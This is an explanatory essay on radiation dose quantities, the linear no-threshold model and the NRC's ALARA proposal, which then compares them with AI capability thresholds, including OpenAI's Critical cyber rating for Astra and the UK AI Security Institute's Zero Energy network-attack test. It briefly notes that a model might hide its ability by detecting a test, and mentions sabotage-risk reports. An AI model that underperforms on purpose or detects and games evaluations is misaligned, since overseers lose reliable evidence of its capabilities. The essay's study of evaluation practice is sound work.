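Photon energy is a more basic difficulty, since it affects even a perfectly calibrated badge worn in the right place. The ICRU considers Hp(10) and H*(10) acceptable estimates of effective dose for photons from 70 keV to 3 MeV. Below that range they overestimate it, because low-energy photons lose much of their energy near the surface, so a point 10 mm deep receives more than most organs behind it. The more worrying error for safety occurs above the range, where they underestimate effective dose because high-energy photons set electrons moving that deposit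 much of their energy deeper in the body.

Otto traces the mismatch to a change in where people are exposed. When the ICRU introduced these quantities, most exposed workers were in the nuclear industry, and the quantities work well at the energies found there. More people are now exposed in other settings, including operating theatres, where energies are very low, and particle accelerators, where they are very high.

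Conventional detectors overestimate staff exposure by a factor of about two at medical X-ray energies (20 to 100 keV), according to Genetay and colleagues. That error is many times the 6% to 10% uncertainty in the calibration laboratory. The same hospital equipment can also cause underestimates. It emits X-rays in pulses of 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, and an electronic dosimeter may miss photons during a pulse because it is still processing earlier ones.

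### ICRU Report 95

In 2020 the ICRU and the ICRP jointly published new definitions in ICRU Report 95. The sphere and the slab disappear. Physicists calculate the new quantities in the same computer models of the body as effective dose, with the same weighting factors for radiation and organs. The new quantity for areas, ambient dose, is

H* = the maximum of E over all standard directions of the radiation

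so it remains conservative about direction. Personal dose, written simply Hp, uses the effective dose for the direction from which radiation reaches the wearer. For the skin and the lens, the report switches to absorbed dose, in line with the ICRP's plan to restate those limits in grays. It also covers protons, muons, pions and helium ions, for which the earlier definitions had no published coefficients.

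Otto calculates that H* is about 15% lower than H*(10) above 200 keV. Below 50 keV, the difference reaches a factor of five for photons of a single energy but is closer to two for the mixture of energies in a real X-ray beam. A nurse whose badge now shows 4 mSv a year from such beams would have about 2 mSv recorded for the same work.

Some existing instruments would need more change than others. Otto found that a common Geiger counter would read about 15% too high, which a new calibration factor can correct. The counter avoids the larger discrepancy below 50 keV only because its metal casing stops those photons, so it cannot detect them. An Austrian dosimeter for long-term outdoor monitoring would read more than five times too high at 15 keV. Metal filters could correct this, but they would also make the dosimeter less sensitive to the small doses it is meant to detect.

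Genetay and colleagues' detector records the energy of each photon, and software calculates the dose under either the old or the new definition, to within 5% for X-ray tubes running at up to 70 kilovolts. A hospital that kept these energy records could recalculate its doses after any later change of definition, which it cannot do from a badge reading in sieverts.

One objection to the new definitions in Report 95 is that a change in the tissue weighting factors could alter what every instrument ought to read. Otto (2025), in *Sensitivity of effective dose to changes in tissue weighting factors*, recalls that the 2007 revision of effective dose left the operational quantities alone, so dosimeters showed the same values as before and most practitioners hardly noticed. To test the effect under the new definitions, Otto removed or doubled the factor for each tissue in turn. Above 50 keV, effective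 dose from photons striking the front of the body changed by less than 5% for most tissues, which is smaller than the existing error in instruments. At lower energies the change reached 60% for the breast and 30% for the skin. Otto considers this manageable because doses at those energies are small, real revisions would be less drastic, and the ICRP revises its general recommendations only about once in a generation. Even so, the largest changes would affect medical X-rays, where the old definitions most need correcting.

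*Fit for purpose* also warns that staff who see their readings halve might think they are safer and use less shielding, which would raise their real doses. If poorer countries could not afford new dosimeters and kept the old system, workers who cross borders would have doses recorded in two different quantities, both in sieverts. Reitz's slides on the EURADOS evaluation, *EURADOS response to ICRU95 final Version*, add that redesigned dosimeters may measure the new quantity less accurately than present ones measure Hp(10), which might require looser test standards.

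These costs would be easier to justify if the change clearly protected people better. In medicine, present readings are too high, so correcting them would make records more accurate but would not in itself reduce anyone's exposure. The case for the change is stronger around high-energy accelerators, where present readings can be too low. The information sheet for the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on the Implications of the International Commission on Radiation Units* (2024) describes sufficient benefit for workers in real workplaces as "not proven".

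The ICRU recommended a gradual transition, and adoption has progressed little. Reitz reports that most respondents to a consultation on the draft favoured the change in principle but opposed it in practice, and thought national laws unlikely to include it before the 2030s. In June 2026, Hajek, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Radiation Protection*, still described the decision on adoption as "upcoming". The IAEA had prepared a technical document to inform the decision and planned workshops in Africa, the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America. The ICRP expects to issue its next general recommendations in the early 2030s, and in May 2026 its dosimetry committee was still discussing a proposal for their content.

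## How well does equivalent dose match the harm that radiation is observed to do?

Researchers study what radiation does to cells, animals and people, and the ICRP uses their results to choose the weighting factors for equivalent dose. Employers then compare the calculated dose with a limit. Some accounts say instead that physicists calculate equivalent dose to compare it with observed health effects. They cite paragraph B64 of the ICRP's 2007 recommendations, but that paragraph concerns conversion coefficients, which turn a physical quantity such as air kerma into a dose.

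Studying health effects in sieverts would be circular. Suppose epidemiologists recorded plutonium workers' lung doses in sieverts and found fewer cancers than expected. They would have calculated those doses by assuming that alpha particles are 20 times as harmful as gamma rays, so they couldn't tell whether that factor is too high or a sievert is less dangerous than they had thought. This is one reason to follow the ICRP's advice, in paragraph 157, to use absorbed dose rather than effective dose in epidemiology.

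### Relative biological effectiveness

The radiation weighting factors come largely from experiments on relative biological effectiveness, or RBE. To find it, researchers compare the absorbed doses of two radiations that produce the same effect:

RBE = dose of the reference radiation / dose of the radiation under study

If 1 Gy of gamma rays and 0.1 Gy of alpha particles cause the same number of tumours in mice, the RBE of the alpha particles is 10.

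A radiation's relative biological effectiveness (RBE) depends on the reference radiation, the effect that researchers count, and the dose. Scientists generally use X-rays or gamma rays as the reference but have never agreed on a particular energy, and in cell experiments the choice changes the RBE. In a common model, the effect of gamma rays at dose D is aD + bD², and the effect of alpha particles is cD. Suppose a and b are both 1 and c is 20. An alpha dose of 0.1 Gy then has an effect of 2, which takes 1 Gy of gamma rays to match, so the RBE is 10. At an alpha dose of 0.001 Gy, the effect is 0.02, the matching gamma dose is about 0.0196 Gy, and the RBE is 19.6. As the dose falls further, the RBE approaches c/a, or 20.

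The ICRP bases its weighting factors on this maximum because equivalent dose is meant for low doses. It then chooses one number for each type of radiation, or one curve for neutrons, to cover every organ and every kind of cancer.

The weighting factor for alpha particles can be checked against some human evidence. Epidemiologists have studied groups of people who took in alpha emitters such as radium, thorium or the decay products of radon gas. The studies suggest an RBE of around 10 to 20 for lung and liver cancer, and less for bone cancer and leukaemia. The estimates vary widely, partly because researchers have to model how much of the material reached which cells. The ICRP found no compelling reason to change the factor of 20 it set in 1990.

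The weighting factor of 20 for alpha particles is therefore at the top of the range found in human studies of lung and liver cancer. Using the bottom of that range would reduce the dose in the earlier lung example from 4 to 3 mSv. For leukaemia, if the true value is below 10, the equivalent dose to the bone marrow overstates the harm from alpha particles more than twofold.

Other weighting factors have even less evidence behind them. Data on heavy ions are very limited and come mostly from cells in dishes, so the ICRP gave them all a factor of 20 as a cautious estimate. It says that astronauts, who receive much of their dose from such particles, may need something more realistic. The ICRP gives photons of every energy a factor of 1, although cell experiments show differences between X-rays and high-energy gamma rays. It considers this good enough for controlling low doses, but not for estimating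 one person's risk after an exposure.

A task group is now reviewing RBE and the weighting factors, and the ICRP (2026) expects a draft for reviewers in 2027.

### The atomic bomb survivors

The Life Span Study follows about 120,000 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, including some residents who were away from the cities when the bombs fell. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from their location and shielding at the time, and have recorded cancers and deaths for decades. According to Harrison and colleagues' summary of the epidemiology, extra cancers rise roughly in proportion to the absorbed dose of gamma rays, from about 50 to 100 mGy up to a few grays.

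The ICRP had to adjust these results before applying them to workers elsewhere. The survivors received their dose almost instantly, whereas a nuclear worker's builds up over years. The ICRP assumes that a dose that is low or received slowly does less damage per gray, so it divides the estimated risk for cancers other than leukaemia by 2, a divisor called the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor. Background cancer rates also differ between countries, so the ICRP averaged its estimates over seven Asian and Euro-American populations.

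It then weighted the cancers by how much harm they do. For every 10,000 people who receive 1 Gy, radiation causes an estimated 1,000 skin cancers and 42 leukaemias (cancers of the bone marrow). Because skin cancer is rarely fatal and leukaemia often is, skin contributes 4 units of detriment after weighting and bone marrow 61.5, out of a total of 574.

That total gives a detriment of 5.7% per sievert for the whole population, or 4.2% for people exposed between the ages of 18 and 64. The ICRP's figure of 5% per sievert for fatal cancer is a rounded version of these. The halving does not apply when someone receives more than 100 mSv quickly. Harrison and colleagues put the risk at about twice the usual figure for doses above 100 mSv received at more than 5 mGy an hour. A worker who received 200 mSv in an accident lasting a few minutes would therefore have an added risk of roughly 2% rather than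 1%.

The 5% is also an average over people with very different risks. The table gives Harrison and colleagues' estimates of extra cancer cases, fatal or not, per 100 people for each gray of gamma rays to the whole body, in a Euro-American population.

| Age at exposure | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| 20–29 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| 30–39 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 40–49 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 60–69 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

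The same dose gives a girl under 10 almost ten times the cancer risk it gives a man in his sixties. The effect of age varies between cancers. The risk of thyroid cancer is more than ten times higher for young children than for people in their thirties, while the risk of lung cancer hardly changes between childhood and the fifties.

The ICRP could calculate a separate effective dose for each age and sex, and Harrison and colleagues suggest that this would make the best use of the evidence. It would also answer the criticism that the system doesn't adequately protect women and children. The ICRP has preferred a single figure so that the same limits apply to all workers.

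### Evidence below 100 milligrays

Most workers receive much less than 100 mGy, and at such low doses the survivor data are hard to interpret because cancer is so common. About 20% of Americans die of a solid cancer, meaning any cancer other than those of the blood. That is about 2,000 deaths among 10,000 people, and chance alone could easily move the number up or down by 40. If each of the 10,000 people received 10 mSv, the 5% figure predicts five extra deaths.

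Radiation's effect becomes easier to detect as a study gets larger, but only slowly. For the predicted extra deaths to be twice the typical chance variation, a study would need about 26,000 people who had each received 100 mSv, or about 2.6 million who had each received 10 mSv. These figures assume that researchers know exactly how many deaths to expect without radiation, and small differences in smoking or diet could hide the effect or be mistaken for it.

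Studies of nuclear workers try to overcome this with very large groups and decades of badge readings. The biggest international one, INWORKS, pools the records of about 310,000 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2023 its researchers reported in the BMJ that the death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). When they counted only doses below 100 mGy, the estimate was about twice as high but less precise. They had little information on smoking, but leaving out lung cancer changed the estimate only modestly.

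A 52% rise per gray amounts to a small increase at the doses workers receive. A worker with a career total of 20 mGy would have a death rate from solid cancer about 1% above normal.

If 20% of people die of solid cancer anyway, a 52% increase per gray adds about 10 deaths per 100 people (confidence interval 5 to 15), which is twice the ICRP's figure of 5%. The calculation is crude because it assumes that the increase in the death rate applies equally throughout life, but it does not support the idea that slow exposure is only half as harmful as the flash of a bomb. An ICRP task group has finished a report on this question, and the ICRP (2026) has scheduled it for publication this year.

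INWORKS and the Million Person Study of American workers and veterans are both still running. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, an article from the American Nuclear Society, reports that both have so far supported a linear relationship between cumulative dose and some types of cancer, even at low doses.

This is the strongest evidence linking dose to cancer, but it does little to test the weighting factors. The survivors and most of the workers were exposed mainly to gamma rays, which have a factor of 1, so their equivalent dose in sieverts numerically equals their absorbed dose in grays. For alpha particles and neutrons, the system relies on the gamma-ray results multiplied by a factor based on much weaker data.

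### The linear no-threshold model

The linear no-threshold model, or LNT, is the ICRP's assumption that risk stays proportional to dose down to zero. Adding up doses depends on this assumption. If the first 10 mSv did no harm and only the excess counted, two workers with 10 mSv each would have no added risk, while one worker with 20 mSv would. A regulator could not then estimate the harm from a collection of small doses without knowing who had received them and when. Adding doses also requires that slow exposures count the same as quick ones at low doses, and that a millisievert from inhaled dust counts the same as one from an external beam.

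Other curves would fit the data at higher doses. In a threshold model, cells repair all the damage below some dose. Supporters of hormesis go further and say small doses are beneficial because they stimulate the body's defences. Three petitions in 2015 asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abandon the linear no-threshold model, partly on this ground. They proposed raising the annual limit for workers from 50 to 100 mSv, and raising the public limit to match. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative national or international scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

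Laboratory work shows that cells repair DNA and that some become more resistant after a small dose, which complicates the assumption of a straight-line relationship between dose and cancer risk. But a threshold for cancer would require repair to be perfect at low doses, which NRC staff judged unlikely in 2012. A 2020 analysis that the agency cites concluded that any threshold could not be higher than about 10 mSv.

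LNT is therefore partly a scientific finding and partly a policy. Above about 100 mGy, the survivor data support it directly. Between about 10 and 100 mGy, the worker studies also support it, but with less certainty. Below that, it is a cautious assumption. The true risk could be lower than LNT predicts, or zero, or somewhat higher if the INWORKS estimate for low doses is right. Harrison and colleagues call effective dose an "approximate indicator of possible risk", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

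### Counting deaths from tiny doses

Collective dose is the sum of the effective doses of everyone in a group, measured in man-sieverts. It helps employers plan work. Suppose a repair would give either six workers 2 mSv each or two workers with more experience 5 mSv each. The collective dose would be 0.012 man-sieverts with six workers and 0.010 with two. The employer has to weigh the smaller team's lower total against its higher individual doses.

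The same arithmetic can produce alarming figures from tiny doses. If 100 million people each receive 0.01 mSv, the collective dose is 1,000 man-sieverts, and multiplying by 5% per sievert gives 50 deaths. The ICRP calls such calculations unreasonable and advises against them. About 20 million of these people could be expected to die of solid cancer anyway, with chance variation in the thousands, so no study could confirm or refute 50 extra deaths. If there were a threshold for harm at even 1 mSv, these doses would cause no deaths.

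The ICRP objects to the multiplication even though it is correct under LNT, because the answer hides very large uncertainties and people quote the number of deaths without the caveats. *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021, ICRP Publication 147) says the results are likely to be "more misleading than informative". It allows more limited uses, such as deciding whether an exposed population needs medical follow-up, as long as the predicted cases appear beside the normal rate of disease.

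The ICRP also asks anyone who reports a collective dose to state the range of individual doses and the period it covers. If the individual doses vary widely, the report should divide them into bands, so that readers can see a few large doses among millions of tiny ones. The ICRP repeats a rule from the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP) that when the collective dose is smaller than 1 divided by the risk per sievert, the most likely number of extra cases is zero. With a detriment of 5.7% per sievert, that value is about 17.5 man-sieverts. If 1,000 workers at a plant received 5 mSv each, their collective dose would be 5 man-sieverts, and the expected number of extra cases would be about 0.3.

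### Why Publication 147 would drop limits in equivalent dose

Publication 147 would set the limits for the skin, hands, feet and eyes in absorbed dose, because the radiation weighting factors describe cancer and heritable disease rather than tissue reactions.

Equivalent dose could overstate the damage that 1 MeV neutrons do to skin. Their weighting factor is about 20, so a skin limit of 500 mSv allows 25 mGy of them. Suppose, for illustration, that they are only five times as effective as gamma rays at damaging skin. The 25 mGy would then do as much damage as 125 mGy of gamma rays. The same limit allows 500 mGy of gamma rays, so it would be four times stricter for neutrons than the harm requires.

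Using absorbed dose would also make the purpose of each limit clearer, because limits in grays would guard against tissue reactions and limits in sieverts against cancer. At present both are in sieverts, and the ICRP has to remind people to state which quantity they mean. The NCRP switched to absorbed dose for its limits on tissue reactions in 2018.

However, plain absorbed dose has the opposite fault, because it treats a gray of neutrons and a gray of gamma rays as equally harmful to the skin, when neutrons usually do more damage. The 2007 recommendations already call for multiplying the absorbed dose by a suitable RBE when assessing tissue reactions from neutrons or alpha particles. Publication 147 postpones the choice of those RBE values. Equivalent dose might therefore be replaced in the limits by another weighted dose with different factors.

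The line between the two kinds of harm has also become less clear. Tissue reactions are supposed to have a threshold, but some researchers think the data on cataracts and on diseases of the heart and circulation show none. If they are right, no limit can entirely prevent radiation from causing these diseases, and regulators setting limits in grays would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, as they do for effective dose. The lack of a threshold for heart disease would have wider consequences, because effective dose currently excludes it. The ICRP has been considering whether to include heart disease in detriment.

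To protect workers from cataracts, the NCRP recommended in 2016 that the United States lower its annual limit for the eyes from 150 to 50 mSv. The NRC calls the findings on cataracts preliminary and points out that 150 mSv is less than half the ICRP's threshold of 0.5 Gy. But the limit is annual, so a worker who received 150 mSv of gamma rays to the eyes every year would pass 0.5 Gy in the fourth year. The present limit is adequate only if a dose spread over several years does less harm than the same dose received at once.

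The limits in equivalent dose remain in force for now, and Publication 147 says they can continue until the ICRP issues its new general recommendations. An ICRP strategic planning group is responsible for producing the new recommendations and may hold consultation meetings on the changes. *Preventing tissue reactions* (Vaillant, Ainsbury and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ICRP's approach to these injuries in preparation for the revision.

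### The US proposal to remove "as low as reasonably achievable"

American rules express the principle of optimisation as keeping doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations while continuing to rely on the linear model.

The proposal began with an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up nuclear reactor construction. The order required the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to evaluate "determinate" limits, which would treat doses below a fixed level as safe. The agency looked at such limits for cancer and rejected them because there is no scientific agreement on a threshold. It found that the linear model remains the most appropriate basis for regulation and that no alternative is ready for use.

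In place of ALARA, the NRC would require specific actions at specific doses, which it calls a graded approach. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, gives the main levels, converted here from rem:

| Worker's expected dose in a year | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Above 1 mSv | Radiation safety training |
| Above 5 mSv | Monitoring of the individual's dose |
| 50 mSv | Dose limit |

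Below 50 mSv, an employer could also decline to add protection by showing that it would cost too much. The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem ($520,000 per person-sievert) as an example of a reasonable cost. At a risk of 5% per sievert, that is about $10.4 million for each fatal cancer avoided. The test makes sense only if risk is proportional to dose even at small doses, so the replacement for ALARA also depends on LNT.

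The proposal would leave the numerical dose limits unchanged, as the NRC says, but it would let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses stayed within a multi-year limit. Companies could apply for higher public limits case by case, and people caring for patients treated with radioactive materials could volunteer for higher doses. The American limit for workers is already looser than the international one, because the NRC kept 50 mSv a year when the ICRP moved to an average of 20.

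ALARA is supposed to balance the cost of protection against the benefit, but the NRC argues that in practice it has gradually come to mean reducing doses whenever a method is available. Employers cannot tell when they have done enough, and inspectors can enforce the rule inconsistently. According to the NRC, companies generally spend far more to avoid a given dose than is worthwhile under its own guidance. The American Nuclear Society has made a similar criticism. The NRC's chairman, Nieh, adds in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* that designers of new reactors need to know in advance what the regulator will require. Employers would remain free to keep their existing programmes.

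The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, replies in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the agency accepts the science but not what follows from it. The group sees no technical reason to stop requiring dose reductions below the limit if there is no safe dose. It fears that companies will spend less on shielding and that workers and people living near nuclear sites will receive higher doses.

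The NRC's evidence of excessive spending is a stronger argument for clearer guidance on cost than for removing the ALARA principle. In 2021 the agency explained that ALARA requires reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It now says another clarification would not permanently solve the problem. But it estimates that the whole package would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, which is little for a change that affects every nuclear plant and many hospitals. The estimate leaves out benefits the agency could not quantify, such as faster design of new reactors.

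A worker who received the annual limit of 50 mSv for two years would reach 100 mSv, where the survivor data begin to show extra cancers. The 5% figure implies an added risk of one in 400 for each year at the limit. The limits are therefore less reassuring than an NRC (2026) press release suggests when it describes them as well below the levels associated with known health effects. Few workers come near the limit today, perhaps partly because of ALARA. Whether doses would rise without ALARA depends on employers' choices.

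The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July, and comments were due by 31 August (National Law Review, 2026). McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported that the NRC expected to finish the rule "in the coming months" and that the Department of Energy had already stopped using ALARA at the sites it oversees. The department did so without a public rulemaking. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so ALARA remains a legal requirement for the plants and hospitals the NRC regulates.

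## How are limits on AI capability set today, and what part do evaluation scores play?

Most limits that AI companies set for themselves resemble the lower levels of the NRC's graded approach, which trigger training or monitoring rather than stop the work. When a model crosses such a limit, the developer must add protections and may then continue. People also use "limit" for legal rules based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and for proposals to ban some systems outright.

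### Safeguard triggers, compute rules and bans

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Each framework describes the abilities that would worry the developer and what it would do if a model had them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. Neither level forbids a model, but a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

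The European Union starts from computation. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, unless its developer shows otherwise, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Engineers often estimate training computation as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the line. With 70 billion parameters and the same text, it comes to 6.3 × 10^24, which is under it.

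A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and benchmark results are among the evidence it may consider. Radiation law similarly uses a source's activity, measured in becquerels, to help decide who needs a licence, but does not treat activity as a dose.

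Computation is useful as a limit because a developer can estimate it before training starts. However, algorithms improve, so models trained with just under a fixed limit of computation become more capable every year.

California combines the two approaches. SB-53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires their largest developers to publish a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law. That framework depends on legal compute thresholds, unlike the company's separate Preparedness Framework.

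An outright ban is still only a proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason in November, objected that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

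A ban is the closest of these measures to a dose limit in its effect, and it would need the most reliable test. A regulator that wrongly decides a model has a precursor trait makes a harmless product illegal, whereas a company that wrongly decides a model has crossed a safeguard threshold loses time and money on unnecessary protection.

### Three thresholds and the evidence behind them

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. One is that the model can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The other is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. Neither condition contains a number, so OpenAI has to decide how many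 systems are "many", how well protected a "hardened" target must be, and how often the model must succeed. A critique of the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations that would settle such questions.

Anthropic uses a number in its threshold for AI research. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, the threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but version 3.1 clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve (Anthropic, 2026). The two could differ greatly, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

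The threshold specifies a factor of two, but no test score corresponds to it. Anthropic would have to compare the actual pace of progress with what it would have been without the model. It had already found an earlier threshold, for automating the work of junior researchers, hard to assess. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that earlier threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

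Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the first level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm. This wording is the nearest of the three to a dose limit because it refers directly to harm, but Google does not say how much expected harm counts as severe. In practice, it runs its own tests, each with an "alert threshold", and looks more closely at any model that exceeds one.

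Companies therefore use numbers in their tests, and occasionally in the wording of a threshold, but rarely to connect the two. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI looked for that connection in all twelve frameworks. They wanted each company to state a tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. They also wanted pairs of indicators. For example, a company might promise that if a model scores above 60% on a hacking test, its filters will block at least 99% of harmful requests. The company should then be able to explain why 99% keeps the risk within its tolerance.

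All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative. The median score for the broader category of risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would still have scored only 39%, lower than in any of the other three categories.

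Across all 65 criteria, scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. SaferAI researchers helped write the standard behind the criteria. The standard borrows from aviation and nuclear power, and a different one would give different totals. The scores are based on what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. Some of the documents have changed since December 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later and now publishes "Risk Reports" that are meant to quantify the risk from all its deployed models.

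### How OpenAI reached its Critical rating

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models in 2026 shows how a company gets from scores to a decision. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to a few days of internal evaluations and to expert assessments. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements.

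OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. It reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company had also begun monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, and estimated that this monitoring took roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

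On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. The evidence came in three parts:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the ExploitBench flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All of them had become public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not known about.
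- Experts set Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file.

The perfect score contributed least to the conclusion. A score of 100% doesn't show how much harder a test Astra could have passed, and the test used flaws that were already known, whereas the Critical level concerns unknown ones. The expert assessments came much closer to the threshold's wording, because Astra did what the threshold describes on real software. OpenAI still had to judge whether one browser and one operating system could represent "many" systems.

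A different test would have given a different impression. The security company Irregular also tested the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, on hacking challenges using real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite. Astra would therefore have been below a threshold that required success at the Elite level, but above one that required 90% on ExploitBench. It also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so labels based on human ideas of difficulty are evidently an unreliable scale for a model.

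### The UK test of two Astra models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published outside evidence on 1 December. Its test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute took five months to design, build and secure it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped with the work and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

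In earlier tests, including the 32-step simulated attack, the institute had planted a weak route for models to find. It planted none for Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own way in.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

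An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended, so they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold, though it gave them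 no passwords or other credentials.

Other conditions made the task harder, or at least left room for better results. The models had no internet access, and a small network has fewer ways in. The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The institute said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, and they bear directly on the second of OpenAI's conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on Zero Energy, so with 95% confidence its true success rate on that network is at least 78%. But the condition concerns hardened targets in general, and the institute tested only one. A few runs on several different networks would help much more with that question than further runs on Zero Energy.

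The test did not decide the rating. OpenAI had announced the rating for GPT-6 Astra three months earlier, and for GPT-6.2 Astra in the system card (a published report on a model's testing) released with the model on 17 November. OpenAI still released both models, restricting the most advanced cyber abilities to approved users and judging the remaining risk low enough.

### Tests that can only rule a capability out

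Testers could show that Astra had crossed a cyber threshold because hacking a test machine harms nobody. OpenAI could watch the model break into a real browser and then report the flaws to the browser's maintainers. Nobody can responsibly test a model's ability to make a biological weapon by having it make one, so most biology tests can only rule a capability out.

Such a test needs a minimum score that any dangerous model would reach. Suppose experts agree that any model able to help an amateur obtain a pathogen would correctly answer at least 60% of a set of laboratory questions. A score of 40% then rules out that ability, but a model that scores 80% may or may not have it. This reasoning fails if the model did not show its full ability, for instance because it detected the test.

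As models improve, they pass more of the tests meant to rule out that they have crossed a capability threshold. A developer can then look for a harder test or act as though the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI took the second option on 7 August, when it tightened its controls before it had settled whether Astra was Critical. Similarly, when Anthropic could no longer confidently use tests to rule out that its models had crossed its AI research threshold, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

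Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In September 2026 it was already treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

AI capabilities involving novel weapons are especially hard to test. Testers know the answers to questions about known pathogens, but they have no answer key for a weapon that nobody has made. They have to use harmless problems that seem to need similar skills, and then judge how similar those skills are.

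Anthropic had also changed the threshold six months before the decision. Version 3.3 of its policy, in May 2026, revised the wording on novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Developers have good reason to improve a definition as they learn more about a danger, but a verdict of "not crossed" can only be compared with an earlier one if both used the same definition. The same problem arises with radiation doses recorded in 1995 and 2015, which may use different weighting factors.

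### Buffers below a threshold

A rule-out test applies only to the model tested, and its developer may already be training a stronger one. A buffer is a safety margin between the result that triggers action and the level at which the danger begins. It gives the developer time to prepare.

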